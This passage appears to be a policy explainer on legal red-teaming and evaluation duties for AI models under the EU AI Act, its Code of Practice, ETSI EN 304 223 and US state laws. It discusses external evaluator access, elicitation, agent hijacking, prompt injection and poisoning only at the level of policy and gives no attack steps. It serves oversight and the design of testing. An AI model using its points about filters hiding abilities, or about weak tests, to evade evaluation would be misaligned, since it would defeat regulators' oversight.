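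The testing is meant to identify and reduce systemic risks. These are specific to highly capable models and could spread widely and seriously affect health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model could pose such a risk by helping people carry out cyberattacks, but not by granting refunds too easily. The duty is therefore narrower than most definitions of AI red teaming.

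The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Open-source models are not exempt. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than the online shop would use for its refund assistant.

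Documentation is a separate obligation. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* lists what these providers must describe in detail:

- their evaluation strategies and results, including criteria, metrics and how they identify limitations;
- where applicable, their measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)";
- where applicable, how the software components fit together.

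The words "and/or" mean that the Act itself lets a company test its own model. The company does not have to publish the documents, but it must give them on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also demand information, get access to a model or have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

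### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, so the Commission may have to raise it.

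The Code is stricter than the Act about independence. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could be easy to abuse, because a company that offers poor conditions may find nobody willing to do the work. A regulator should therefore ask what conditions the company offered.

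Evaluators should also get adequate access, which can include a model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. Testers who can only use the finished product may not be able to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it. However, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. It adds that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous.

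The Code also requires thorough elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. This might involve giving the model better tools, more computing time or extra training. A provider that ran only old, standard attacks would probably fail to meet these requirements, because new attacks can succeed far more often, as they did in CAISI's study of agent hijacking.

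Signatories carry out lighter evaluations at set points during development, and these do not have to meet the Code's full testing rules. They must complete a full risk assessment before release and finalize their safety framework, which describes their whole process, at least two weeks before release.

Signatories of the Code report to the AI Office on the measures and processes they have used. The Code also calls for them to track relevant information before a serious incident happens, because it may otherwise be scattered or lost, as happened at OpenAI with the early signs of its agents' message board.

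The Code covers models, not the systems that companies build on them. But signatories accept that their assessments should consider the software around a model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. This partly follows OWASP's recommendation to test the model and product together.

### What a provider can cite without a red-teaming standard

Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols", but the international specification on red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, is unfinished. This does not suspend the duty, because the law gives providers three ways to show that they comply:

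1. They can rely on a code of practice until a European harmonised standard is available.
2. They can follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission requested to support a particular law. The law then presumes that they comply with whatever the standard covers.
3. They can use "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses.

The Commission's FAQ mentions only the first and third for these models. The first is weaker than it may appear because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A signatory can use the Code to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still find its testing inadequate.

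Annex XI also gives providers some freedom, because they may use methods other than public protocols. A provider could use Part 2 of 29119 for planning, Part 3 for records, OWASP's manual for the attacks, and NIST's draft AI 800-2 for reporting on benchmarks, but it would have to explain why this combination was adequate for its model. METR (2025) offers a template safety framework based on the Code, with sections on the evaluation teams' qualifications and resources and the rigour of their tests. Anyone may reuse the template, though METR does not present it as ideal.

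Part 7 would help signatories once it is published, because the Code allows them to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects. But Part 7 would not automatically become a harmonised standard.

Article 55 also creates some tension between standardisation and adversarial testing. A company can standardise a benchmark by fixing the questions and the grading, but fixing the attacks in adversarial testing would exclude the improvised ones that find new flaws. It makes more sense to standardise the work around the attacks, such as the rules of engagement, the logs and how testers count attempts.

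### What a regulator can check

The AI Office can easily check whether the documents exist, who the testers were, which version of the model they attacked and how many attempts they made. With access to the model, it can also repeat the reported attacks, although a different result may be due to chance.

It is much harder to check whether the testers searched well enough. A company can honestly report that 1,000 attacks failed when a more skilled team would have succeeded in a day. The AI Office would need its own testers, or outside experts, to discover this. Article 55 also sets no maximum attack success rate, so even an accurate rate does not show whether the company has done enough.

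The EU's rules for threat-led tests of financial companies are far more specific:

| Matter | Article 55 and the Code | Threat-led tests in finance |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | Before release and when certain conditions arise | At least every three years, unless the regulator changes the interval |
| Length | No minimum in Article 55 | At least 12 weeks for the attack |
| Scenarios | No number in Article 55 | At least three |
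| Reports | Documents on request, and reports to the AI Office from signatories | Deadlines for the attackers' report, the defenders' report and the summary |
| Regulator's conclusion | Whether the provider meets its legal duties | Whether the company carried out the test properly |

The financial rules show that legislators can regulate a red-team test in detail without listing the attacks. Those legislators could draw on the voluntary TIBER-EU framework, which was already several years old when the rules took effect. Some of the details would not suit AI. A 12-week minimum, for example, could be too long for a small update to a model and too short for a new one. A rule that requires providers to disclose any help they gave the testers would be easier to apply to AI.

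### High-risk systems and Article 15

A different part of the Act covers high-risk systems, regardless of model size. The bank's loan model is high-risk because the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but the shop's refund assistant probably is not.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The list does not name prompt injection, though "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" could include it.

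Article 15 describes the result that providers must achieve but does not specify how to test for it. The Commission is only supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy and robustness. A bank probably could not show that its model withstands adversarial examples without trying some, but the article does not specify how many to try or who should try them.

The wording also leaves it unclear whether some attackers are covered. Systems must resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, but a fraudster who adjusts the figures in a loan application uses the system as any applicant would, so it is debatable whether they are unauthorised. The bank should test for this anyway. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* also finds legal difficulties in Article 15, and argues that both robustness and cybersecurity require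 resilience against disruptions to a system's performance.

*Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests evidence that a provider could collect. One yes-or-no item is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A provider could truthfully answer yes after a very weak test. Reports that follow the 29119 templates would give an assessor more to examine, including deviations from the plan and remaining risks.

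### The new timetable

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason legislators gave was that the standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have the standards and guidelines before they have to comply.

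If the bank starts using its loan model before December 2027, Article 15 will apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. It is unclear whether retraining would count as such a change, even if testers regard the retrained model as a new system.

The amendments also affect companies that build high-risk systems on a model rented from a supplier. The company and the supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. A bank, for example, could use this agreement to get permission to red-team the model and advance notice of retraining.

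Another amendment may lead to more red teaming than Article 55 does. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if they lack adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible. Providers have to consider foreseeable attempts to get around those safeguards, and trying such attempts themselves is the best way to find out whether they work.

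Testing an AI system for child abuse material can itself be a crime. The amending regulation states that the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming, but only where national law provides a defence. Testers therefore need legal advice for each country, and signed rules of engagement are not enough.

### European standards and ETSI EN 304 223

A provider that follows harmonised standards for high-risk systems will have a presumption of conformity, but in July 2026 the legislators still described the standards as delayed. They also told the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety laws together. Systems can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the relevant requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital components, but they must still meet the article's requirements on accuracy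 and robustness.

One European standard on AI security is already available. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, comes from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute and is free to download. It separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"):

| Subject | Provision | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Developers test every model, application and system as part of a security assessment | Requirement |
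| Deployment | The organisation that deploys the system tests it first, with the developer's support | Requirement |
| Reused models | Developers and deployers rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use | Requirement |
| Testers | Independent security testers with relevant technical skills do the security testing | Recommendation |
| Results | Developers share their findings with the organisations that deploy the system | Recommendation |
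| Major updates | Developers treat the update as a new model and test it again | Recommendation |

The requirement to rerun evaluations is useful for the shop, because the shop could not simply rely on the supplier's report. But a developer could conform to EN 304 223 without using independent testers or retesting after a major update. The standard's threat modelling provisions mention attacks such as data poisoning and model inversion, but it does not specify which attacks the tests must include, how many attempts to make, or a pass mark. It does not cite ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. ETSI refers readers to a separate document, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing conformity. The standard covers only security, so a red team looking for biased or false answers needs another document.

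EN 304 223 is a European standard, but European standards are not automatically harmonised. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no directive or regulation connected with it. A provider can cite the standard as evidence of good practice, but should not expect it to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

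### State laws in the United States

Three American states have passed laws for developers of the most capable models. They rely mainly on disclosure:

| Law | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
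| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of the three laws appears to name a testing method. But California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so Part 7 could become relevant there once it is finished.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit differs from a red-team test because an auditor can examine a company's records without attacking its model. The audits' value will depend partly on how specific the companies' frameworks are. If a company commits only to "extensive red teaming" in its framework, an auditor can confirm little more than that some took place. More specific commitments, such as two outside teams, four weeks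 of access and a retest after every repair, can each be checked against the contracts and test logs.
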